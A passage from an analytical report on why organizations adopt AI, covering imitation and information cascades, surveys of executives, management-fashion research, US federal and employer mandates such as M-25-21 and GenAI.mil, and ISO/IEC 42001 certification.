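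If the first two agencies in the cascade saw the same demonstration, the third will count their purchases as two pieces of evidence when there is only one. The real case may be worse than in these figures, because a vendor chooses what to demonstrate. A demonstration that would look impressive whether or not the system suited the buyer provides almost no information about whether to buy it.

### Learning, competing and fitting in

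In the cascade model, agencies copy because they want to make the right choice. An organization seeking legitimacy has reason to copy even a system it knows won't improve its work. Lieberman and Asaba (2006), in *Why do firms imitate each other?*, add a competitive motive. They divide theories of imitation into two groups. In one, firms follow others who seem to have better information. In the other, firms copy their rivals to keep up with them or to limit competition.

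All of these motives can lead organizations to copy one another, and people often confuse them. In a simulation described in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), language models play firms deciding whether to adopt AI. A cautious, medium-sized financial company notices that most of the market has adopted, reasons that "we're falling behind competitors if we wait longer", and buys. The paper presents the case as consistent with an information cascade and describes the firm's reasoning as shifting towards legitimacy, but the quoted reason is about competition. The example illustrates how executives might discuss the decision, but a language model's account of a fictional company is not evidence of what real companies do.

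One way to tell the motives apart is to see how a herd responds to bad news. A cascade rests on very little evidence, however long it has lasted, so one credible public finding can break it. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity driven by sanctions or a wish to be like others, which becomes more robust as more people join. If a respected laboratory reported that a popular screening tool performed no better than chance, agencies that had bought it because they took others' purchases as evidence that it worked should reconsider quickly, but those that had bought it to look modern might keep it for as long as it served that purpose.

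Tonsillectomy is one of the 1992 paper's main examples of a cascade, but it is hard to classify. For decades surgeons removed children's tonsils more or less routinely, without controlled studies to support the practice. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national rate and others three times as much, and only medical opinion could explain the difference. This looks like doctors following other doctors. But cascades are supposed to be fragile, and this practice lasted a long time, even though a committee of Britain's Medical Research Council called it a "routine prophylactic ritual". Perhaps the criticism reached few surgeons, or perhaps professional habit and parents' expectations kept the operation going after the evidence for it had come into question.

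The remedy depends on why an organization copies. Better evidence, such as published trial results, should help organizations that copy to learn. It will do less for those seeking approval, unless a regulator, funder or professional body also makes clear that waiting is respectable. A firm worried about its rivals needs other reassurance, such as a reason to think that they will wait too or that it could catch up cheaply later.

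### Copying the common and copying the successful

Two simulations published in September 2026 compare ways of copying. The first, in *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026), followed 1,000 firms over 100 periods. Each firm could observe about four neighbours, and 1% of firms started with a digital technology. The firms' thresholds for adopting it averaged 70%, but a tenth of the firms were much more receptive than the rest.

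Under one rule, a firm adopted when the share of all its neighbours with the technology reached its threshold. This is frequency imitation. Under the other, it counted only the neighbours that were worth more than itself. The difference was enormous. When firms copied what was common, the technology hardly spread, and a typical run ended with 1.2% of firms using it. When they copied the successful, a typical run ended at 90%, and in 99% of runs adoption took off rapidly enough to meet the researchers' definition of a cascade. (They use the word for fast, widespread adoption. These firms have no private evidence to disregard, so it is not an information cascade in the sense used above.)

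This result suggests that copying common practices is a poor way to get a new technology started. It seems to be weaker evidence against the idea that organizations adopt AI because everyone else has it, since much of the result comes from the design. When 1% of firms have a technology and most firms wait until about 70% of their neighbours do, few will ever adopt it. The comparison does not cover a field in which half the members have already adopted, and DiMaggio and Powell expected legitimacy to become the main reason for adopting a practice only after it had spread past some threshold. A technology could therefore spread at first because firms copy successful adopters, and later because it has become common.

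The simulation also gave the technology a very large advantage. Firms that had it earned an average return of 150% per period, compared with 15% for the others. When the researchers reduced this tenfold advantage to twofold, cascades occurred in only 8% of runs, and at 1.5 times there were none. Each firm had four neighbours, and a single successful adopter among them could be enough to persuade it to adopt. When the researchers required at least two, the cascades disappeared, but they returned in simulations with larger peer groups and enough early adopters.

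"Success" here means a firm's total value, so copying successful firms is closer to trait imitation than to learning from what the technology did. Copying works in the simulation because the technology does make firms richer. Outside the simulation, a rich firm may have bought AI because it could afford to, and its competitors may then take its profits as evidence for the purchase and copy it without learning anything about AI.

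The position of the early adopters also mattered. In a network close to the tipping point, cascades occurred in 47% of runs when the first adopters were random firms, 86% when they were the best-connected firms, and 16% when they were clustered. If real fields are at all similar, a vendor has good reason to offer generous terms to a well-known bank or ministry, because other organizations will see it become a customer.

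The second simulation examines what happens when a field turns experience into "best practice". Almirall and Tucci (2026), in *From Individual to Social Imitation*, represent each of 100 firms as a set of 32 to 96 yes-or-no choices. The choices interact, so one that helps one firm may harm another. Each firm first improves by changing one choice at a time until no single change helps. It can then copy some of its best-performing neighbour's choices, or take a bundle from a shared catalogue of combinations that recur among the ten best firms. The catalogue resembles the general advice that consultants and trade associations draw from successful cases. Whichever source it uses, a firm can copy blindly or first estimate how several options would work alongside its existing choices.

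Firms that adopted practices from the catalogue without evaluating them did no better than firms that blindly copied a neighbour. On a scale from 0 to 1, their best solutions differed by at most 0.005. Evaluating the catalogue's options before adopting them was the best approach in 51 of the 69 settings tested, and adopting them blindly was best in none. The catalogue helped most on larger problems, where a single neighbour offered too few options. But most of the immediate gain came from the evaluation, and firms that carefully evaluated parts of one neighbour's arrangement did about as well at first.

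A firm whose estimates had a correlation of 0.5 with the real value of each option still kept about half the benefit of evaluation, but the benefit almost vanished when the estimates were unrelated to the real value. Opacity matters most for copying when it leaves firms with such uninformative estimates. A firm that compares five AI systems using benchmark scores that have little to do with its own work may choose no better than a firm that picks one blindly.

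The simulated community could not tell which practices had made the best firms successful without comparing those firms with ones that had done badly. A field that learns about AI mainly from vendors' success stories has the same problem, and collecting more of these stories will not solve it.

A few capable organizations may not be able to do the testing for everyone. In Almirall and Tucci's simulation, a minority of firms that evaluated their options raised average performance, but only because they did better themselves. The blind adopters around them gained nothing. Almirall and Tucci say that their model does not represent the AI industry. In its main version, evaluation takes no resources and is always accurate, which makes it look more useful than it would be in practice. The simulated evaluators also keep their findings to themselves. Real organizations could share theirs, although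 another firm would still have to work out whether the findings applied to it.

### The fear of falling behind

Simulations can show what a motive would do, but not how common it is. People often cite a survey for that, which IBM conducted with Oxford Economics between February and April 2025 among 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries. According to IBM's *CEOs Double Down on AI While Navigating Enterprise Hurdles* (2025), 64% agreed that the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand their value. Only 37% said it was better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" in adopting technology. The survey report, IBM's *5 mindshifts to supercharge business growth* (2025), adds that 61% thought competitive advantage depends on who has the most advanced generative AI.

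IBM's results for individual countries were similar. The share of CEOs investing before they understood the value was 69% in India (*Indian CEOs Double Down on AI Investments to Drive Long Term Innovation*) and 62% in the UK and Ireland (*2025 CEO study*, 2025).

The 64% figure is the share of executives who agreed with a statement about "some technologies", not AI in particular. It does not measure spending, and an executive who bought one speculative tool and ten well-tested ones could truthfully agree with the statement. The technology site Tech.co therefore misreported the finding under the title *Most AI Spending Due to Fear of Falling Behind, According to IBM* (Mousicos, 2025).

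Even a perfectly worded survey question would not make clear why executives fear falling behind. They might fear losing customers to a competitor with a better product, which is an ordinary commercial reason to invest, or they might fear looking out of date to investors. Buying something before understanding its value may also be reasonable, since a small purchase may be the cheapest way to learn what it is worth. The survey also cannot show what these executives would have done without the fear, though some would no doubt have invested anyway.

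IBM also has an interest in the subject, because it sells AI and consulting. In the study's foreword, its vice chairman, Gary Cohn, writes that leaders who are not using AI and their own data "are making a conscious business decision not to compete". IBM is thus encouraging the fear that its survey measures, though this doesn't mean the figures are wrong.

People who install AI systems sometimes give a harsher account. In *Strach, prestiž, FOMO* (Brejlová), an article on the Czech technology site Lupa.cz, David Strejc, who founded the AI installation firm Apertia, guesses that perhaps one AI investment in five makes sense. He thinks the other four often happen because a competitor has "it", and describes AI as an item in a presentation to the supervisory board that somebody has to tick off. When asked what the system should achieve and how they would know if it had, his clients tend to fall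 silent or say "efficiency". This is one person's impression of the companies he meets, and he has some reason to see others as careless because his firm sells careful installation. Still, a researcher could learn more by asking buyers his question before a purchase than by asking them afterwards whether they had been afraid.

### What following fashion brings

What happens to organizations that follow the crowd would be better evidence of their motives. Researchers have studied this as management fashion. *Fashion waves in information systems research and practice* (2009) defines such a fashion as a relatively transitory belief that a certain technique leads "rational management progress", and finds that information technology has its own fashions. In an earlier paper, Ping Wang proposed that a concept's popularity in public discussion of information technology makes organizations more likely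 to adopt the innovation behind it.

In *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, Wang (2010) studied the consequences of IT fashions for 109 large American companies, drawn from the Fortune 500 lists of 1994 to 2003. The study covered eight technologies and related practices that had each been fashionable for a time, including e-commerce, data warehouses, customer relationship management and enterprise information systems. Wang compared press coverage and technology budgets with each company's later reputation, financial performance and chief executive's pay.

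Companies whose names appeared more often in articles about a rising technology had better reputations the following year. A 1% increase in these mentions went with a 0.52% higher score in *Fortune*'s ranking of admired companies, even for companies that had not invested in the technology. The same increase went with about 0.27% higher pay for the chief executive. Each extra million dollars invested in the technology went with about $45,000 more in pay for the chief executive, however the company performed, and with a reputation score 0.66 points higher on the ten-point scale. The reputation estimate cannot hold for large budgets, since an extra $14 million would raise the score by more than the scale's full range.

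Being mentioned alongside a fashionable technology made no difference to a company's financial performance. Companies that invested more than their peers in these technologies did worse the next year but better by the third year. Most of the technologies became a normal part of work after the excitement passed. Wang contrasts them with fashionable management techniques such as quality circles, which many companies dropped without much lasting benefit.

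These findings are good evidence that a technology can bring organizations approval before it improves their performance, or even if they never use it. They are weaker evidence about why companies bought it. A manager who expected losses in the first year and gains in the third would have made the same investment as one who wanted to impress *Fortune*. Well-run companies may also be more likely both to be admired and to invest early, and measuring reputation a year later does not rule this out. Several of the eight technologies turned out to be worth having, so the results do not support dismissing a technology as useless because it is fashionable.

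Fashion and careful testing conflict most directly over timing. Companies that adopted a technology while enthusiasm was still growing gained in reputation, but those that adopted it after its press coverage had peaked did not. The earlier adopters would usually have had fewer results from other users to learn from. A chief executive who waited two years to see how a system worked elsewhere might have made a better purchase but received less credit for it.

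## How do governments, funders and employers compel adoption?

Coercive pressure works through dependence. Whoever controls budgets, contracts, permissions or jobs can make the use of AI a condition of getting them. This pressure is harder to ignore than fashion, which a company can disregard if it accepts looking dated. A federal agency cannot easily ignore the office that reviews its budget, and an engineer cannot easily ignore the manager who writes their performance review.

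Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, who set out resource dependence theory in 1978, argued that control over an organization through a resource it needs is strongest when the resource matters a great deal, its controller can freely decide who gets it, and there are few other sources. A federal agency, which depends heavily on one budget process and one president, therefore has less room to refuse than a contractor with plenty of private customers.

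Suppose a system would bring an agency a benefit *B* at a total cost *C*. Without outside pressure, an agency that judges well adopts the system when *B* > *C*. If a superior will impose a penalty *P* for not adopting, and has a chance *q* of noticing, the agency adopts when *B* + *qP* > *C*, which can be true even if the system is useless. A superior who wants more adoption can raise the penalty, watch more closely or lower the price, all without knowing *B*. Outsiders also learn less about *B* from an adoption made under pressure than from a voluntary one.

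### The budget office's memorandum

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees spending and management across the US executive branch. In April 2025 it replaced the Biden administration's rules with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, blamed a widening gap in AI adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". On this view, agencies were adopting too little AI and had to be pushed to adopt more.

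The memorandum tells agencies to "lean forward on adopting effective, mission-enabling AI" and sets deadlines counted from 3 April 2025. Some apply only to the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act.

| Deadline | What an agency has to do |
|---|---|
| 60 days | Name a chief AI officer |
| 90 days | Convene an AI governance board (large agencies) |
| 180 days | Publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI (large agencies) and a plan for complying with the memorandum (all agencies) |
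| 270 days | Revise internal policies and write one on generative AI |
| 365 days | Document the required safeguards for high-impact uses |

None of this requires an agency to buy a particular product or meet a quota. An agency may declare in writing that it does not use AI and does not expect to, but it must post that declaration on its website, and a large agency must publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI use regardless. An agency that holds back therefore has to explain itself. This pressure is more like the pressure on free schools to find themselves a principal than an order to install a machine. It also directly makes agencies more alike, since they all acquire the same offices and fill in strategy templates from OMB.

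The safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Examples include deciding who gets a benefit, diagnosing patients and identifying criminal suspects. For such uses an agency has to follow seven minimum practices:

- test the system before deployment;
- assess its likely impact, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it;
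- monitor it in use;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight;
- give those affected a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- collect feedback from users and the public.

If a high-impact use does not meet these requirements, the agency must safely end it. On paper, this is a strong rule that directly addresses the worry that agencies will depend on systems they do not understand. OMB also anticipated that many agencies would have no access to a vendor's code, model or data. These agencies may instead query the system and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and receive the results. Querying the system can work well for finding common errors, but having the vendor run the tests requires the agency to trust the vendor's account of its own product.

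The memorandum allows several exceptions. It does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its minimum practices. Small pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The officer may also waive a practice that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The same officer is responsible for promoting AI across the agency. Combining these duties may be better than having someone promote AI with no responsibility for risk, but it makes it awkward for the officer to stop a popular project.

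### The AI Action Plan

The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) went further than M-25-21, which leaves agencies to find suitable uses for AI. The plan recommends requiring agencies to give every employee whose work could benefit from frontier language models, the most advanced kind, access to them and training, as far as practicable. Access would come first, with uses expected to follow.

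The plan describes slow adoption by large, established organizations as the bottleneck to getting value from AI, and calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry. It recommends that the Defense Department draw up a list of workflows to automate. Once AI can successfully do one of these, the department should try to switch to it permanently, as quickly as practicable. The plan sets no test for success, even though the decision to switch depends on it.

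Elsewhere the plan acknowledges that specialists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", and that this makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposes research on interpretability, better evaluations, and test sites where companies could try AI tools quickly if they commit to sharing their data and results. Agencies in a cascade know about each other's purchases but not each other's trials, and this sharing would give them that missing knowledge. The plan therefore does take evidence into account, but it recommends adoption and research at the same time, without requiring adoption to wait for the research.

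It also uses federal money to put pressure on states. Agencies that distribute discretionary AI funding are to consider a state's AI regulations and limit the funding if those regulations may make it less effective. A state can therefore lose money for making adoption slower or more careful for organizations within its borders, even if it has not refused to adopt anything. That loss may be enough to discourage other states from doing the same.

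### Licences for less than a dollar

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, arranged low prices for agencies. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency, and six days later it announced a $1 offer of Claude to all three branches of government. In late November 2026, GSA's *Buy SI* (the agency now writes "super intelligence" for AI) still listed Google's Gemini at 47 cents per agency, xAI's Grok at 42 cents and Perplexity at 25 cents, all until February or March 2027.

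A cheap licence lowers *C* almost to nothing, at least at first, while others in the government are making it harder to refuse. The licence does not compel adoption, but an agency that doubts the value of a chatbot can no longer say that it cannot afford one.

There is a good argument for such offers. Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, said that agencies wanted to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy purchase. GSA also advises agencies to define a specific problem first, begin with a small group of users and measure the results. An agency that followed this advice would base its decision on its own needs and results rather than on fashion.

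But the trial price does not last. The first OpenAI agreement expired on 30 September 2026, by which time more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT, according to MeriTalk. The new agreement charges for use at half the normal rate until the end of 2028. Anthropic now offers a 40% discount on use. Agencies can leave, since the OpenAI deal has no minimum order, but they will decide after their staff have spent a year fitting the tool into their work. Agencies that never measured results will have little to base the decision on except how much people use the tool.

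GSA credits its AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings. That figure presumably compares the discounted prices with the usual ones, so it would overstate the savings if some agencies would otherwise have bought nothing.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon is the plainest case of adoption by command. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a portal that at first offered a version of Google's Gemini, on 9 December 2025. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* quotes the instruction to staff to learn the tool and "incorporate it into your workflows immediately". According to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025), some employees had already seen an invitation pop up on their screens and wondered whether it was a cybersecurity test. Posters and an email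 from Hegseth reassured them. BGR adds that the launch came without training or technical guidance.

The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, grew from 80,000 users to 1.5 million in its first six months (Constantin, 2026). By September, it had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026). More than 3 million service members, civilians and contractors are eligible, so up to two-thirds of them used it that week.

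Use by 2 million people is weaker evidence that they find a tool useful if the head of their department told them to log in than if they chose it themselves. The figure of about half a million "power users" in Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, is more informative, because nobody needs to use a chatbot heavily to obey an instruction to try it. On these numbers, perhaps a quarter of weekly users have made it a substantial part of their work, though this doesn't show whether the work is better.

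Pentagon officials boasted of using the portal to generate reports for Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Congress can compel the department to submit a report much more easily than it can compel a thoughtful one. If few people read the reports closely, AI may save a great deal of tedious work at little loss, but an error in an important report may also go unnoticed.

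On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to its generative AI portal, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. It had planned to add Claude too, but Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the model's use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon demanded freedom to use it for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. A California judge ruled against the government in August 2026, but in September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under a different law, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

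The dispute shows that coercion can extend beyond the agency to its supplier. A developer that wants the Pentagon's business has to accept the Pentagon's terms, and other developers can see what happened to the one that refused. The dispute also shows that a superior can order an agency to stop using a system, as well as to adopt one, for reasons unrelated to the system's performance.

### What agencies report

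The results of this pressure are hard to count. Federal civilian agencies have to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, of which 1,818 were deployed or in pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The inventory excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so it omits GenAI.mil.

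Global Government Forum calculates that disclosed federal AI uses rose 105% from 1,757 in 2024. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a smaller rise of 70% because it starts from a fuller 2024 count, the 2,133 uses cited in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. Even 70% overstates new activity. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop this was mainly because it began reporting research uses it had previously left out. Without NASA, the rise is about 51%.

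The inventory of federal AI uses shows no sudden acceleration after memorandum M-25-21. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the 2025 total at five times the 2023 total, which implies roughly 700 uses in 2023. Agencies therefore added about 1,400 entries in 2024, before the memorandum, and about 1,500 in 2025. Pressure from the top may still have had an effect, since the Biden administration was also encouraging adoption and reporting rules changed in both years. But growth was already under way, so the new orders should be credited with it only cautiously.

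The inventory is also poorly suited to detecting what the Action Plan asked for. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies report ordinary commercial AI products in a consolidated form instead of listing each use. A system that sorts benefit claims may therefore have its own entry on the main list, while a chatbot available to 50,000 employees does not. Remarks by Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, better indicate how widely chatbots have spread. FedScoop quoted him as saying that in 2025 more than three-quarters of the large agencies reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

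Canada's federal government listed just over 400 AI systems at 42 institutions in its first public register, in November 2025. The American list is about nine times as long, but the US government is several times larger, and it counts use cases rather than systems, one of which may support several use cases. The difference may be due as much to how each government counts as to political pressure.

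Orders can also create demand for AI indirectly. FedScoop reports that part of the health department uses AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders on diversity programmes. Nobody had to tell its staff to use AI, because they had many documents to check and a superior who wanted it done.

The pressure to adopt AI then passes from agencies to their contractors. Brookings found that contractors helped develop 72% of the fully deployed AI uses for which agencies said who developed them. When an agency publishes a strategy for using more AI, its contractors have an obvious reason to include AI in their next proposals, and then to make sure their own employees know how to use it.

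### From investors to workers

In a company, pressure to adopt AI runs from investors to the board, the chief executive, managers and finally workers. Investors can sell their shares or vote against directors, and boards set the chief executive's pay. The evidence that investors and boards press for adoption is mostly indirect. Wang found that chief executives earned more when their companies invested in fashionable technology, regardless of how the company performed, which is consistent with boards rewarding adoption. Shareholders also press for caution. At Apple's annual meeting in February 2024, 37.5% of votes supported a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines.

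Some employers explicitly require staff to use AI. In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation. The company would ask about it in performance reviews, and teams that wanted more people would first have to show why AI could not do the work. Duolingo announced similar rules the same month. In June, Business Insider reported that Julia Liuson, a Microsoft executive, had told managers that using AI was "no longer optional" and that they should consider employees' use of it when judging performance. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, went further. He said on a podcast that August that he had given engineers about a week to start using AI coding tools and had fired some who had no good reason for not doing so.

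Employers were still tying evaluations and promotions to AI use in 2026. Business Insider reported that Meta planned to judge employees that year on what they achieved with AI. In February, the Financial Times reported that Accenture was tracking how often some senior staff logged in to its AI tools and would consider this in promotion decisions.

These employers measure different things, which probably matters more than how strict they are. Log-ins are easy to count, but an employee can meet the requirement by asking a chatbot for a recipe. Achievement is harder to measure, but measuring it gives employees a reason to drop a tool that wastes their time. Another merit of Shopify's rule on new posts is that someone has to examine whether AI can do a particular job, although a team that badly needs another person is not a neutral judge.

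There is little good evidence on whether such mandates work. A fair test would compare similar teams with and without a mandate, but employers have not published such results. In 2025 the coaching company BetterUp and researchers at Stanford surveyed 1,150 American office workers, 40% of whom said they had received AI-generated work in the past month that looked finished but lacked substance. The researchers partly blamed indiscriminate orders to use AI, but their survey does not establish this, because people may produce such work without being told to use AI.

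Employers also cannot rely on staff to judge whether the tools help. In a randomized trial with early-2025 tools, METR found that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Coding agents are now far more capable, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a warning. They had no reason to exaggerate, unlike an employee whose promotion depends on using AI.

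Mandates may do the most harm by discouraging workers from reporting failures. Workers are often the first to see a system fail, but if their manager treats reluctance as a fault, they may quietly work around the errors. The organization will then know less about the system than if it had let them choose whether to use it. But some tools become useful only after practice, and a firm requirement can get people through the frustrating early weeks. Requiring workers to try a tool and report honestly on it would bring most of that benefit with less risk.

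### Demand from below

Federal agencies sometimes seek AI systems without being ordered to. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 agencies were clamouring for Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities, while the White House offered no guidance on using it. The White House had earlier tried to ban Anthropic's products. Coercion is therefore a poor explanation for this demand. An agency that defends computer networks has a practical reason to want the model, especially if attackers may soon have something similar. It may also want the model because other agencies do.

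Still, the agencies wanted guidance as well as the model. Their staff may have been convinced of the model's value but unwilling to act without permission from someone who could later punish them.

Brookings interviews with federal technologists support this reading. Many worked in cautious, hierarchical agencies where adopting AI carried a penalty. They already wanted to adopt it, and White House directives under both Biden and Trump protected them by removing that penalty. The same directives could still be a burden to a reluctant manager. Brookings also suggests that linking AI to job cuts may have made some staff more hesitant, so pressure can be counterproductive.

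Agencies' capacity also limits what orders can achieve. In 2025 large agencies reported an average of 211 AI uses each, and small agencies an average of five. Their missions differ, but a small agency may also lack the staff and money to do what the memorandum requires.

### Orders to be careful

Governments, funders and employers can use others' dependence on them to compel caution as well as adoption, and until recently researchers more often described them compelling caution. In *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 studies of AI and data in government, consulted 21 experts and listed 13 challenges, such as poor data, opaque algorithms and weak governance. They judged which of DiMaggio and Powell's pressures shaped each challenge, and linked coercive pressure to 11 of the 13. Most of these coercive pressures concern budget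 limits or laws and rules on data, privacy, transparency and accountability, and few would push an agency to adopt AI sooner.

The review is less useful for deciding which pressure matters most. Nikiforova and colleagues link normative pressure to all 13 challenges and mimetic pressure to seven, so most challenges have at least two explanations and several have all three. These links are the researchers' interpretation, checked by experts, rather than measurements. The studies also date from 2024 or earlier, before the American orders of 2025. Still, the findings make it hard to argue that coercion always speeds up adoption. M-25-21 compels both adoption and care, and the EU's AI Act mostly compels care.

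The amount of care an order produces depends on who decides where it applies. Memorandum M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for screening job applicants. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that tools which support the evaluation of applicants probably fall outside this stricter category. Both positions can be right if a person really makes the decision. But the advice allows an agency to use more AI in hiring with fewer checks, without any change to the memorandum.

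Orders to be careful may also be harder to enforce than orders to use AI. The Small Business Administration should have convened an AI governance board by July 2025, but in September 2026 its inspector general was still telling it that it needed one and that it needed to classify high-impact uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). A missing board is easy to spot, but an inspector checking whether an agency has classified its systems correctly has to learn what each one does and how much staff rely on it. A department checking whether staff use AI can simply count how many people logged in last week.

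## How do professions, consultants and standards make AI the expected practice?

People also adopt AI without being told to, because they come to see it as part of doing their job properly. A radiologist who works without software support, or a compliance officer whose company has no AI policy, may begin to look out of date to colleagues elsewhere. People under this normative pressure mostly agree with it, so they may not recognize it as pressure.

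### How a template travels

Shared training spreads a practice slowly, as each year's graduates take what they learned to different employers. Staff who change jobs also bring knowledge of particular systems. A head of informatics who set up an alert system at one hospital will find it easiest to set up the same one at the next, and can vouch for it. To an outsider, the hospitals' choices look like independent endorsements, although both rest on one person's experience.

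Professional networks spread advice between people who have never worked together. Davies, a data protection officer at a company, wrote *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The article describes a standard that organizations could use to govern their AI, and was written for people with jobs like Davies's. Nobody had to act on it, but readers whose employers had no AI management system would have learned what good AI management was supposed to look like.

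Consultants are paid to carry templates from one client to another. A firm that has written an AI policy for one bank can adapt it cheaply for another. KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2025) explains to potential clients what the standard is, how to implement it and how to obtain a certificate. DiMaggio and Powell noted that large organizations choose from a small set of major consulting firms, which therefore spread a few models widely. They classed both this and the movement of staff as imitation rather than professional norms, so the boundary between the two pressures is not sharp.

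There is a good case for hiring consultants, because one who has seen twenty AI projects has probably seen more failures than any single client. Buyers don't learn about these failures when they can see only each other's purchases. But confidentiality limits what a consultant can pass on, and a consulting firm that earns its fees from implementation has less reason to advise a client to wait.

### ISO/IEC 42001

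The standard that Davies and KPMG describe appeared in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes by which an organization governs the AI it develops or uses. ISO (2023), the international standards body, presents the standard as a way to manage AI across an organization "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

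An organization that wants a certificate sets up the required policies, roles and risk assessments, and an accredited outside body audits them. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), certification is voluntary and typically lasts three years, with an audit every year. The standard has the same structure as ISO's standards for information security and quality management. A company that already holds those certificates has much of what it needs in place, so getting one more is probably an easy decision.

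A large customer can put pressure on its suppliers to adopt a voluntary standard. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires every supplier of AI systems to provide independent assurance, either by commissioning an assessment against Microsoft's own AI requirements or by submitting an ISO 42001 certificate. Microsoft's purchasing software checks a supplier's compliance status before a contract can go ahead. A supplier with many customers has reason to prefer the certificate, since other customers may accept it too.

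Well-known organizations have started to obtain ISO 42001 certificates for AI management. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced one in November 2024, and the law firm Clayton Utz followed in June 2026 (So, 2026). Auditors issued the earliest certificates under general rules for certifying management systems. ISO (2025) published rules specifically for auditing AI management only in July 2025, on the grounds that this work takes specialised knowledge.

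Certification is still rare, however. Aventra, a Malaysian technology company, put the number of certified organizations at fewer than 400 worldwide when it joined them in October 2026. The figure comes from the company's own press release, which presents Aventra as part of an elite. *LAAF* (2026) describes the evidence on adoption as thin. The standard's promoters present adopting it as what a responsible organization does, but most organizations do not yet take it for granted.

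ISO 42001 can speed up AI adoption by removing an objection, although it does not require anyone to use AI and an organization that followed it carefully could reject a system as a result. In a release carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026), Aventra promises that certification lets corporate clients "entirely bypass" months of vendor review. But the standard governs an organization's processes, as *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* points out, so a certificate does not establish that any particular system is safe. It helps somewhat if the buyer would otherwise have checked nothing, but a buyer who drops a planned trial because of it loses the step most likely to reveal whether the product suits its work.

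### When doing without AI needs a defence

Professional expectations gain legal force through the standard of care. In a negligence case, a court generally considers what a reasonably competent member of the profession would have done, and it gives considerable weight to what other members usually do. Adoption can therefore encourage more adoption. An organization under outside pressure weighs the penalty for refusing as well as the benefits and costs. Here, no superior has to set that penalty. It rises as more peers adopt the tool, whether or not the tool works, because anyone who went without it must justify a less common choice.

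Courts can also depart from custom. In the American case *T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost barges in a storm that radio forecasts had predicted. Most tug owners did not yet supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners of these tugs liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. English courts usually accept a practice that a responsible body of doctors supports, but since the *Bolitho* case of 1997 they have been able to reject one that does not withstand logical analysis. Good evidence for a tool can therefore make it legally risky to go without it before most of the profession has it, while a doctor who refused to use a common tool can be protected if there is good evidence against it.

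Professional bodies and courts have mostly warned against careless use of AI. The American Bar Association's ethics committee wrote in July 2024 that lawyers might conceivably one day have to use generative AI to do certain tasks competently, but it imposed no such duty. Under the Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in force since January 2025, AI use by lawyers and judges "may be expected" and should not be discouraged. The phrase most naturally means that people will probably use AI, not that they must. In June 2025 the High Court in London warned lawyers that citing cases invented by AI could lead to contempt proceedings.

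In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance on how hospitals should govern and monitor AI tools. The guidance treats the use of AI as ordinary enough to need rules, which may gradually make abstaining look unusual. It does not, however, make it a fault to do without AI.

### A sepsis model that spread before outsiders tested it

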